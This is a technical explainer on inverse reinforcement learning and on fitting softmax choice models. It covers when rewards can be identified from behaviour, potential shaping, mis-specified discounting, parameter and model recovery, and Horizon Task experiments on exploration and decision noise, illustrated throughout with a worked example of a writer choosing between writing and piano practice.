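An entropy-regularised agent tries every action, so if it can reach every state from every other, an observer can learn both the policy and the transition probabilities from a long enough record. Even if the observer also knows λ and γ, they still can't determine the value function V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v(s), exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal and v the true value function.

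With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves n of the reward's numbers undetermined, one for each state.

The writer has two states, so her policy leaves two numbers free. She decides to write 73.1% of the time whatever she is doing tonight, and the logarithms of her two probabilities are −0.313 and −1.313. Three choices of v give these rewards:

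| Tonight | Decision for tomorrow | Reward if v is 0 for both states | Reward if v is 2 for writing, 0 for practising | Reward if v is 0 for writing, 4 for practising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Write | −0.313 | 0.687 | −0.313 |
| Writing | Practise | −1.313 | 0.687 | −3.313 |
| Practising | Write | −0.313 | −1.313 | 3.687 |
| Practising | Practise | −1.313 | −1.313 | 0.687 |

We can check the last column using an evening of practice. Deciding to write has a Q of 3.687 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.687, and deciding to practise has a Q of 0.687 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.687. The exponentials are 39.9 and 14.7, which sum to 54.6, so she decides to write with probability 39.9 / 54.6 = 0.731. The logarithm of the sum is 4, the value that v assigned to practising. The same calculation for an evening of writing gives a probability of 0.731 and a value of 0.

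The three columns describe very different people. In the first, she does not care how she spends her evenings but likes deciding to write (D = 0, E = 1). In the second, she prefers writing and gets nothing from the decision itself (D = 2, E = 0). In the third, she much prefers playing the piano but gets so much satisfaction from deciding to write that she usually does so (D = −4, E = 3).

If the agent were perfectly optimal, with no entropy bonus, the observer would learn even less. As Cao and colleagues note, a reward that is the same for every action makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

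### Potential shaping

The three rewards are related by a transformation that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ, called a potential, can be any function of the state. Over a long sequence of steps, the amount added on arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent cannot change its starting state, so its best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for agents without an entropy bonus, in any environment with the same discount factor. Designers can therefore use this shaping to give a learning system hints without changing its best policy.

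For example, the writer might start with D = 2 and E = 0. We then subtract 3 from her reward each time she decides to practise tomorrow, and add 6 during each evening of practice. At a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 6 tomorrow is worth 3 tonight, so the two changes cancel and her decisions stay the same. But she now has D = −4 and E = 3.

Rewards are also ambiguous when they can depend on the next state as well as the action. Suppose a publisher accepts one manuscript in ten. A writer who gets 10 from acceptance and nothing from rejection behaves just like one who gets 1 from submitting, whatever the outcome. Skalse and Abate call this change in reward redistribution. They prove that two rewards give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by a combination of shaping and redistribution, and they prove the same for entropy-regularised policies. The two writers would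 behave differently if the publisher started accepting half of all manuscripts.

### An older version in econometrics

Economists faced this problem well before the recent work on inverse reinforcement learning. In 1987 John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace a bus engine. Rust added Gumbel noise to the payoff of each option in each month, which gives the same choice formula as the entropy bonus.

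In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that the choices in such models determine the payoffs once the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the noise and the payoffs of one reference option. Researchers often set the reference option's payoffs to zero when they have no outside source for them.

That convention can affect the conclusions. If a researcher sets the writer's reward for deciding to practise to zero in both states, the only reward that fits has D = 0 and E = 1. The researcher would then report that the writer does not care how she spends her evenings, even if D = 2 and E = 0. The normalised model predicts her decisions perfectly as long as nothing changes, but it wrongly predicts that becoming more patient would make no difference.

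### A second environment

Observing the agent under a different discount factor, or in an environment where its actions have different effects, can show which reward is right. An experimenter can't easily make someone more patient, but can lower the effective discount factor in a known way by adding a chance that the task ends after each step. The table gives the probability that the writer decides to write under four conditions. In the third, a coin toss overrides her decision half the time. In the fourth, she makes her last decision before a known deadline and will never carry it out.

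| D | E | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 | Coin toss half the time, discount factor 0.5 | Last decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.858 | 0.622 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| −4 | 3 | 0.731 | 0.354 | 0.881 | 0.953 |

Any of the last three conditions, combined with the first, identifies both D and E. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, for example, the log-odds are E + 0.5D and E + 0.9D, so their difference is 0.4D. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward stays the same and the two environments differ enough, the policies determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour.

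They also prove a result for deadlines, assuming that the reward does not change over time, the final payoff is known, and the actions are varied enough that the agent can divide its time between states in many different ways. Another solution is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, which forces E to be 0, so D must be 2.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the requirement that the environments differ enough into a test that a computer can carry out. Both environments must give the same reward, so

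λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a)v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a)v₂(s′)

for every state and action. These are linear equations whose only unknowns are the values v₁ and v₂, two for each state. The test uses a matrix with one row for each state and action and one column for each unknown. For action a, the rows are [I − γ₁T₁, I − γ₂T₂], where I is the identity matrix and T₁ and T₂ are the matrices of transition probabilities for that action. The rank of the matrix is the number of its rows that remain after removing those that combinations of the others can reproduce. With n states, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. It can't be 2n, because the constant is always free.

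For the writer with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the rows are (0.5, 0, 0.1, 0), (−0.5, 1, −0.9, 1), (1, −0.5, 1, −0.9) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.1). The second and third rows have the same sum as the first and fourth. This is the only redundancy, so the rank is 3, as the test requires. If both discount factors were 0.5, the last two columns would repeat the first two and the rank would be 2. With three agents in three environments, the required rank is 3n − 1.

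Rolland and colleagues ran the test on 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed. A grid of 100 squares also passed, where the agent's moves did not always go as intended and failed at two different rates.

An environment can pass the test and still be of little practical use. If the writer's discount factor changed only from 0.5 to 0.51, the difference in log-odds would be 0.01D, so an error of 0.1 in measuring that difference would produce an error of 10 in the estimate of D. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the same measurement error would produce an error of only 0.25. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can also make a low-rank matrix appear to have a higher rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test for estimated probabilities.

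The method relies on λ staying the same, as does the comparison of stakes in single choices. If the writer had D = 0 and E = 1, but her temperature fell from 1 to 0.56 when the discount factor changed, her log-odds would rise from 1 to 1.8, as they do for the writer with D = 2 and E = 0.

### When more environments are not enough

Suppose the writer also likes rain. Nothing she does affects the weather, so this preference doesn't affect her decisions, and an observer could watch her in any number of climates without learning about the preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identified, even up to a constant, if some part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. Economic models often include such variables, for example demand and share prices.

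It may be possible to predict behaviour without identifying the full reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which shows whether every reward that fits the behaviour observed in some environments also leads to the right policy in a new one. They tried it on a grid where wind pushes the agent. They never identified the full reward, but after observing agents under four distributions of wind, they could predict behaviour under others.

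In a standard 400-state model of how much a firm invests, two environments gave a rank of 552, but identifying the rewards required 799. The fitted rewards still predicted the firm's policy in a third environment, where its productivity was much more volatile.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can also help. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, remaining capital and investment, they recovered the weights exactly. An observer who considers only a short list of possible goals makes a much stronger assumption of the same kind.

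### Learning from a finite record

The results so far assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. Two recent papers study how quickly the error shrinks as data accumulate. They handle the identification problem in opposite ways.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses one long record of a single agent. From all the rewards that fit the agent's policy, it selects the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often it occurs. It does not try to recover the agent's true reward. For the writer, the selected reward has D = 0.4 and E = 0.8. An observer's estimates would approach these values as the record grew, even if the true values were D = 2 and E = 0.

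In return, their guarantees require only one environment. The observer must know λ and γ, the agent's behaviour must settle quickly into a stable pattern, and no action can be too rare. If a model with a fixed number of parameters can represent the policy, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observed steps. The main bounds also assume that the transition probabilities are known, but Belomestny and colleagues construct a second estimator for when they are not.

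Learning is slower if the observer assumes only that Q varies smoothly with the state. The squared error then falls roughly as N to the power −2m/(2m + d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the state and m measures smoothness. With m = 2, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about 3,200 times as much in ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no estimator can improve on that exponent under the same assumptions.

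Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that the reward is identified. The observer sees n separate attempts at a task with a fixed number of steps. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and any change in the weights must change behaviour. The writer can satisfy this assumption when there is a deadline, because the final decision depends only on E and earlier ones depend on both D and E. Adding a weight for rainy evenings would violate it.

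Once the amount of data n is large enough, the squared error in the weights provably falls as 1/n. The KL divergence between the agent's behaviour and the behaviour the fitted reward predicts also falls as 1/n, towards the lowest level the model can reach. Earlier guarantees for imitating an agent this way improved only as 1/√n, so cutting the error to a tenth took 100 times as much data instead of 10 times. The new bounds do not require the agent to visit every state often.

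The measure of error in the weights counts a direction more heavily the more it affects behaviour. The total error can therefore be small even when the estimate is badly wrong about a feature that hardly influences the agent's actions. The guarantees also hold when the agent does not follow the assumed model, but the estimates then approach the best-fitting weights, which may not describe what the agent wants.

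### When the assumed decision rule is wrong

Every method for inferring a reward assumes a rule that connects rewards to behaviour. Skalse and Abate compare the three most common: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. They first ask what behaviour reveals about the reward under each rule when that rule is correct.

For Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised agents, every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order if the environment does not change. The remaining ambiguity therefore doesn't matter for finding a good policy in that environment. An optimal agent reveals which actions are best but generally not how the others compare. If it always chooses goal A from A, B and C, its choices don't show whether B is better than C, whereas a softmax agent's occasional choices of B and C do. None of these three decision rules guarantees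 good predictions in a new environment.

Skalse and Abate then ask what happens if the agent follows one rule and the observer assumes another. They call a model robust to an error if the observer would still infer a reward equivalent to the true one, for example one that ranks all policies in the same order. A model is robust in this sense to a wrong temperature, because apart from shaping, the error only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

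Being wrong about the discount factor is much worse. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in it or in the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the writer's discount factor is 0.5 but the observer thinks it is 0.9. The observer will accept any reward for which E + 0.9D = 1, including D = 4 and E = −2.6. But with her actual discount factor, that reward would give log-odds of −2.6 + 0.5 × 4 = −0.6, and she would usually decide to practise.

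An error of just 0.01 in the discount factor could have a similar effect. An observer who thought it was 0.51 would accept D = 200 and E = −101, which would also make her favour the piano. A method that penalises large rewards would avoid such extreme numbers, but her decisions alone do not rule them out.

These errors matter in practice because people probably do not discount by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate cite many behavioural studies suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that they are most impatient when a reward is close. In 2016, Owain Evans and colleagues built an approximate form of hyperbolic discounting into inverse reinforcement learning. In 2021, Chan and colleagues tested a range of psychological models and confirmed that using the wrong one can cause large errors in the inferred reward. They also found that reducing the mismatch reduced the errors, which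 suggests that better models of human planning are useful even if they are imperfect.

### Values or planning errors

A more ambitious observer might try to learn the decision rule and the reward together from the same behaviour. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that this is impossible without further assumptions, in a paper called *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward into a policy. Many combinations produce the same policy. If someone always writes and never practises, for example, at least three explanations fit:

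- She plans perfectly and is rewarded for doing exactly what she does.
- She always does what is worst by her own lights, and what she does is exactly what she wants to avoid.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Each of the three explanations above needs only that description and a few extra lines, for instance to define a reward for following it, so all three are about as simple as any explanation can be.

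The true explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is therefore likely to be longer, though they do not prove this for real people.

The softmax rule allows something similar to the second explanation, because reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Ordinary softmax models rule this out only by assuming that β is positive. Both versions predict the same behaviour, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help. For example, a friend who believed that the writer was acting against her own wishes would try to help by hiding her manuscript.

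The complexity result holds only up to a fixed number of lines, which depends on the programming language. A language designed to describe human psychology might therefore make the true explanation the shortest, but its designer would have supplied the missing assumption by building it into the language.

Pooling data from many people does not solve the problem either. If they share the same planning errors, a shorter program can describe all their behaviour, but a few more lines are enough to define a reward for doing whatever that program describes. Requiring rewards to depend only on outcomes, such as a finished book, would rule out rewards for following a routine. It would still allow the explanation in which every sign is reversed, so that people have the opposite goals and choose the worst actions for achieving them.

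More promising replies use something the observer already knows. Suppose the observer knows that the writer wants money, and someone pays her each time she decides to write. She will write more often if she acts on her wishes, less often if she always acts against them, and just as often as before if she follows a fixed routine. The observer has to know that she wants the money, because someone who hated money and acted against her own wishes would also write more often. The observer must also assume that she plans in the same way for the book as for the money.

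An observer could apply the same idea on a larger scale by studying a person's mistakes in tasks where the goal is known, then using the results to interpret behaviour where the goal is unknown. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested methods that learn the planner and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, this approach ran into significant practical difficulties.

The observer could also ask the writer what she wants. Her answer is more behaviour, so using it means assuming that she knows her own goals and reports them honestly. People routinely assume this about each other, and it is enough to rule out that she secretly hates writing. It would not settle how much she values the book compared with the piano, because people can be sincere about what they want and still misjudge how strongly they want it.

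## Simulations: recovering goal values from limited data

An experiment may record only a few hundred choices from each person, so estimates can be badly wrong even when the parameters are identifiable. In simple cases, a formula gives the likely size of the error. For more complicated models, researchers simulate agents with known parameters and check whether fitting the model to the simulated choices recovers those parameters.

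### Error in the log-odds

Suppose an agent with a uniform baseline chooses between goals A and C n times, and picks A with probability p each time. The observed frequency of A has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in the frequency changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. The estimate of βΔu therefore has a standard error of about

1/√(np(1 − p)).

With 100 choices, the standard error is 0.20 if p is 0.5, 0.33 if p is 0.9 and about 1.0 if p is 0.99. Strong preferences are the hardest to measure because the agent rarely picks the other goal, C. If p is 0.99, it picks C about once in 100 choices, and an observer would need about 900 choices to bring the error down to 0.33.

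An agent that picks A over C 99% of the time has a 37% chance of never picking C in 100 choices. If that happens, the observer can't get a finite estimate of βΔu, because the probability of 100 choices of A in a row, 1/(1 + exp(−βΔu)) raised to the power 100, keeps rising as βΔu grows. A fitting program will return the upper limit the researcher set, or whatever large number it had reached when it stopped searching. The choices still support a lower bound, since a run of 100 would have less than a 5% chance if βΔu were below about 3.5.

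When Δu is known, the error in the estimate of β is the error in βΔu divided by Δu. The estimate is poor when the gap in value is very small, because the agent chooses almost at random whatever its β, and when the gap is very large, because the agent almost never picks the worse goal. The error in β is smallest when the agent picks the better goal about 92% of the time.

### Parameter recovery

No simple formula exists for most models with several parameters. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend testing the fitting procedure on simulated data:

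1. Choose parameter values across the range expected in real participants.
2. Simulate an agent with those values in the planned experiment, with the same options and number of trials.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices exactly as one would fit it to real ones.
4. Repeat this for many sets of values, then plot the recovered values against the true ones.

A wide scatter means the experiment is too small or poorly designed for the model, and a consistent shift means the estimates are biased. Wilson and Collins add that a programming error can cause either and is, in their experience, fairly likely. They also advise checking whether the recovered parameters correlate with each other when the true ones do not, because such a correlation shows that one parameter is compensating for another.

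### Learning rate and inverse temperature

That kind of compensation is common when agents learn the values of their options from experience. In the standard model, an agent that receives reward r from an option updates its estimate Q of the option's value to

Q + α(r − Q),

where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. It then chooses by a softmax with Q in place of u. The researcher fits α and β, and works out the values from the rewards the agent received.

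Suppose A gives a reward of 1 every time, and both options start with a value of zero. The first reward raises βQ(A) to αβ, so an agent that learns slowly but chooses consistently behaves like one that learns quickly but chooses erratically. The table gives the probability of choosing A over an option still worth zero.

| Rewards received from A | α = 0.05, β = 4 | α = 0.1, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
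| 5 | 0.712 | 0.694 |
| 20 | 0.929 | 0.853 |

Telling a choice probability of 0.712 from one of 0.694 would take over 2,000 choices, but a learner makes only one before the next reward changes its values. Later choices are more informative because the values approach 1 and the choice probabilities then depend mainly on β. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, point out that α is identified in this model, and that β is also identified once the modeller assumes how much a reward is worth. The trade-off between α and β therefore comes from limited data.

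In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, the feedback was deterministic, and the learning rate α and temperature were so strongly anti-correlated that the researchers could not estimate both. They fixed α at 0.06 for everyone and then recovered the other parameters almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99. But the simulated learners had the same fixed α, so this result does not show how the other estimates would change if real people learned at a different rate. The researchers therefore repeated their model comparison with six learning rates from 0.01 to 0.20.

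The trade-off is milder in *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences*, which reports a correlation of −0.243 between the recovered inverse temperature and the recovered learning rate for better-than-expected outcomes. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 participants who each made 160 choices between pairs of pictures, with separate learning rates for gains and losses. They fitted each participant separately by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. The correlation between true and recovered values was 0.61 for β, 0.48 for the gain learning rate and 0.79 for the loss learning rate.

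Recording response times as well as choices can help. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* fitted the two together and found a lower learning rate in patients with schizophrenia. Earlier softmax fits to choices alone, including some to the same data, had missed this difference.

### How noise affects recovery

Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 learners, each making 1,000 choices between two slot machines that paid out 20% and 80% of the time. They recovered β best when it was between 1 and 10, and recovered α less well when β was outside that range. A learner that has settled on values of 0.2 and 0.8 picks the better machine about 65% of the time when β = 1 and about 99.8% of the time when β = 10.

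The range of parameter values that can be recovered depends on the task. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* tested values of β from 1 to 36 and found recovery difficult only at the bottom of the range, where choices are nearly random. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), the learning rate was recovered adequately only when its true value was between 0.1 and 0.3 and noise was low to medium. Above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with the true learning rate and mostly reflected the amount of noise. A researcher comparing two groups in that range could mistake a difference in noise for a difference in learning. This may also be why Schaaf and colleagues recovered the learning rate for gains poorly, since that rate averaged 0.70 in their simulated participants, compared with 0.25 for losses.

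Noise can also obscure parameters unrelated to learning. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulated agents that had to look at an object in a T-shaped maze and remember it to choose the correct arm. An observer who already knew the agent's goal and the maze's layout tried to infer the agent's rate of forgetting, a probability between 0 and 1. With the softmax parameter τ set to 3, the average error after 100 steps was 0.009.

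Zhu and colleagues then compared τ values of 1, 3, 5 and 10. The error became low at 1, 3 and 5, but at 10 it fell more slowly and stayed higher. They explain that a high τ makes actions more random and therefore less informative. However, the formula in their paper multiplies value by τ, which would make actions least random at 10, so it is unclear whether low or high τ made actions more random in the simulations.

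An influence that the model omits can look like noise. Suppose an agent with β = 1 values A one unit more than C, but a habit adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing whichever option is on the left. If A appears on each side half the time, the agent picks it 95% of the time when it is on the left and 27% when it is on the right, or 61% overall. An observer who ignored the sides would estimate β at 0.45. When Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a side bias, they recovered both α and β much more accurately after adding a term for the bias to the fitted model.

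### Model recovery

Researchers often want to know which of several models an agent follows. To test whether their experiment can distinguish the models, they simulate data from each one, fit every model to each data set, and count how often the model that generated the data scores best. The usual scores penalise extra parameters. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for example, an additional parameter improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than half the natural logarithm of the number of choices, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 choices.

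Wilson and Collins tried this with five models of the slot-machine task. When the data came from the most complex model, which combined learning from rewards with a tendency to repeat choices, model comparison selected the correct model only 30% of the time. When the data came from the simplest, which chose at random with a fixed bias, it always did. Someone with real data needs to know how likely the selected model is to have produced them. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, that probability is 97% when the complex model is selected but only 54% when the random model is, because noisy learners also look random. Making the simulated agents less noisy made the models much easier to tell apart.

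Model comparison can easily miss a weak influence. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) simulated agents that mixed learning from rewards with a simpler local rule. When the weight on rewards was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, BIC correctly selected the mixture for all ten agents. When the weight was 0.1, BIC selected the local rule alone for six of the ten, which would lead a researcher to conclude that rewards had no effect on those six.

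In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of check on models of how people choose which goal to practise. In their best model, a goal's value depends on past performance and on how many possible solutions remain untried. They simulated this model with the parameters that best fitted their participants and reported "tight correlations" between true and recovered values.

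Because past successes affect a goal's value, the simulated participants also had to learn how to achieve their goals. Molinaro and colleagues could not fit their full model of this learning directly, so they took its parameters from a simpler version. The simulations therefore test the model of goal choice only on agents that learn in roughly this way.

To test model recovery, they simulated each participant three times with every model. The procedure generally identified the model that had generated the data, but had some difficulty distinguishing the best model from a version in which people also favour or avoid goals that share parts of their solutions. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that untried solutions matter than that shared parts have no direct effect.

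### The observer's prior

Fitting each person separately ignores what the other participants' choices reveal about the plausible range of parameter values. Hierarchical fitting assumes that individual parameters come from a group distribution, and estimates both together. The group distribution then acts as the observer's prior for each person. The table shows the effect of normal priors with a mean of 2 on estimates of βΔu from 100 choices.

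| Choices of A | No prior | Prior with standard deviation 1 | Prior with standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.66 |
| 90 | 2.20 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 3.62 | 2.10 |
| 100 | Infinite | 3.93 | 2.11 |

The wider prior barely changes the estimates for people who chose both goals often. It moderates the extreme estimates, which were the least certain, and gives a finite estimate for someone who never picked C. The narrow prior outweighs the data, so even someone who chose A and C equally often appears to have a strong preference for A.

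A suitable prior can improve recovery considerably. When Schaaf and colleagues used group-based priors, the correlation for β rose from 0.61 to 0.83, and with hierarchical fitting it rose to 0.84. The correlation for the gain learning rate rose from 0.48 to 0.61 with group-based priors and 0.63 with hierarchical fitting. But they drew the simulated participants from the same distributions they used as group-based priors, and a researcher with real participants cannot count on such a close match.

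A poorly matched prior can make estimates worse. *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies*, which describes the method that Molinaro and colleagues used, tests fixed priors centred on a learning rate of 0.5. When the true rate was 0.1, narrowing the prior made the estimates less accurate. Pooling unlike groups carries a similar risk. In *The Periaqueductal Gray Selectively Supports Reversal Learning During a Flexible Discrimination Task*, the researchers fitted mice that had learned only one rule separately from mice that had also learned its reversal, because they expected pooling to inflate the first group's learning rate.

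Priors can also come from a pilot study. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* built a prior from 20 pilot participants after finding that, with a flat prior, some parameters could not be identified from the available trials. *Bayesian Workflow for Generative Modeling in Computational Psychiatry* also used a separate pilot sample of 20, which avoids using the same data both to set the prior and to estimate the parameters.

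If the choices cannot identify a parameter, the prior determines its estimate. Suppose an observer knows that βΔu is exactly 4 but has no other data on β or Δu. With equally wide normal priors on their logarithms, both centred on zero, the best estimate is β = 2 and Δu = 2. If the prior on β is instead very tight, the best estimate is β close to 1 and Δu close to 4, with a small reported error for β.

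A recovery test may not expose this problem. If we simulated many agents whose log β and log Δu were drawn independently from the first pair of priors, the correlation between true and recovered log β would be 0.71, even though the choices determine only the product of β and Δu. This is because a large product makes a large β more likely. *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences* describes correlations above 0.55 as good. The recovered values of β and Δu would be perfectly correlated although their true values are unrelated, which would reveal the problem. Refitting with a different prior would also reveal it.

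### When the model is wrong

A researcher can complete a recovery study before recruiting any participants, so its success is not evidence that people follow the model. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario because the process behind real behaviour is probably much more complex than any model fitted to it.

Schaaf and colleagues could compare this best case with real behaviour because 69 people did their picture task twice, five weeks apart. The table gives the correlations between the two sessions under hierarchical fitting.

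| | Simulated participants | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Learning rate for gains | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.86 | 0.21 |

The simulated participants had the same parameters in both sessions, so random choice and estimation error explain only part of the low correlations in real people. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the rest, because personality scores had correlations of 0.68 to 0.93. People may have changed how they learned between sessions, or the model may describe their learning poorly. The recovery test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

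A researcher can check whether a model describes behaviour by simulating it with the fitted parameters and comparing the results with the real data. Wilson and Collins take an example from Palminteri and colleagues, who simulated a learner in a task where the better option sometimes became the worse one. A model that repeats past choices fitted the learner's behaviour better than one that repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure. But when the better-fitting model was simulated, its choices did not depend on rewards and never adapted when the options reversed. Neither model had generated the data, and comparing how well they fitted could not have shown this.

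## Experiments on what the temperature measures

Since β is the log-odds produced by one unit of value, a fitted β of 0.1 means little until we know the unit. For example, a β of 0.1 per point in a game is 10 per dollar if each point pays one cent. Ratios of β are easier to interpret, provided the unit stays the same. Franke and Degen imagine running the same experiment online and in a laboratory, and finding a β twice as large in the laboratory. Doubling β squares the odds, so if the online participants picked the better of two options three times as often as the worse, the laboratory participants would pick it nine times as often.

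Franke and Degen also describe a unitless measure, which rescales the agent's average value so that 0 means choosing at random and 1 means always choosing the best option. The three-goal agent with values of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1 scores 0.575. If C becomes unavailable, the agent scores 0.462 with the same β. The measure therefore describes how well an agent does with a particular set of goals. Neither the measure nor β explains why the agent sometimes passes over its best goal.

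### Rival interpretations

The table lists seven explanations of a finite β, with a manipulation that should change β if the explanation is right.

| What β reflects | Manipulation | Expected change in β |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in valuation | Make values harder to learn or judge | Falls |
| Sensitivity to stakes | Pay more for each point | Rises per point |
| The price of processing information | Make attention more costly | Falls |
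| Deliberate exploration | Give the agent more chances to use what it learns | Falls |
| A wish for variety | Encourage variety when there is nothing to learn | Falls |
| Differences between people | Fit each person separately | Rises |
| The observer's ignorance | Add a missing influence to the model | Rises |

The last two manipulations change only the analysis. If they raise β, part of the apparent randomness came from the model rather than the participants. The others change the participants' situation, but several of them are expected to lower β, so a fall in β alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A change in the goals' values or in the baseline can also look like a change in β.

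*Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning changes with age, reports that the inverse temperature showed one of the more consistent differences between age groups. It adds that researchers could interpret the parameter as either exploration or decision noise, and that the two are sometimes hard to distinguish.

### More choices ahead

Someone leaving town tomorrow has little reason to try an unfamiliar restaurant, while someone staying for a month can go back if it is good. *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) uses this idea to separate two ways of exploring. In directed exploration, the agent adds a bonus to the value of options it knows less about. In random exploration, it chooses more erratically, and so sometimes tries an option that looks worse.

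Their experiment, the Horizon Task, consists of short games with two slot machines. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe the design in detail in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*. Each machine pays between 1 and 100 points, with a standard deviation of 8, and one has a higher average than the other. The experimenter dictates the first four plays of every game. In some games the participant sees two payouts from each machine, and in others one payout from one machine and three from the other. The participant then makes either one free choice or six. The analysis uses only the first free choice, because at that point the one-choice and six-choice games differ only in how many choices remain.

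The fitted model gives the log-odds of choosing the left machine as

(ΔR + AΔI + B)/(√2σ),

where ΔR is the difference in average observed payout, A is the information bonus, B is a bias towards the left and σ is the size of the decision noise in points. ΔI is 1 if the left machine is the less familiar one, −1 if the right one is, and 0 if the participant has seen both equally often. In this notation β is 1/(√2σ) per point. With σ = 5, a participant picks a machine that looks 10 points better 80% of the time, and with σ = 10, 67% of the time.

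Wilson and colleagues found that both information seeking and decision noise increased when more choices remained. Feng and colleagues reported the same pattern in 46 people. On average, the information bonus rose by about 1.0 standard deviation of the individual changes. Decision noise rose by about 1.1 standard deviations in games with unequal information and 0.9 in games with equal information. Neither machine should receive an information bonus when information is equal, so a badly modelled bonus could not have caused the extra noise in those games.

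Differences between people cannot explain the result either, because the researchers fitted each participant's choices separately and made the comparison within participants. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* similarly notes that using the single-choice games as a baseline controls for individual differences in variability. A constant bias towards one machine would shift the curve relating ΔR to choice sideways, but the longer games flattened it.

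A change in values is harder to rule out. In a long game, the first choice earns only one of six payouts, so participants may care less about losing a few points on it. Halving the weight on ΔR has exactly the same effect on the log-odds as doubling σ, A and B. The experiment therefore shows that people follow the observed payouts less closely when exploring is useful, as expected if they explore deliberately, but it does not show that they do so by adding noise.

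A review by Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues concludes that many organisms use both directed and random exploration.

### The same game twice

Some of the variability in the Horizon Task could come from influences that the model leaves out. For example, a participant might avoid a machine whose last payout was low, even if its average was high. If the model uses only averages, such choices look random, although the participant would make them again in the same situation.

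In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) tested this by secretly repeating every game. Their 65 participants saw the same four dictated plays, with the same payouts, twice in one session, several minutes apart. If something about the payouts determines the choice, participants should choose the same machine both times. If the variability is random, the two choices should be independent once we allow for the influences in the model. Someone who picks the worse-looking machine with probability q should then switch machines between the two games with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 32% when q is 0.2.

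Participants often changed their answers, but less often than independent choices would imply. This was true in short and long games and with equal and unequal information. After fitting a model with both kinds of noise, Wang and Wilson attribute at least 14% of the variability to the payouts participants saw and up to 86% to other sources. The 86% is an upper limit on randomness because it includes the consistent effects of anything that differed between the two occasions, such as tiredness or the outcome of the previous game.

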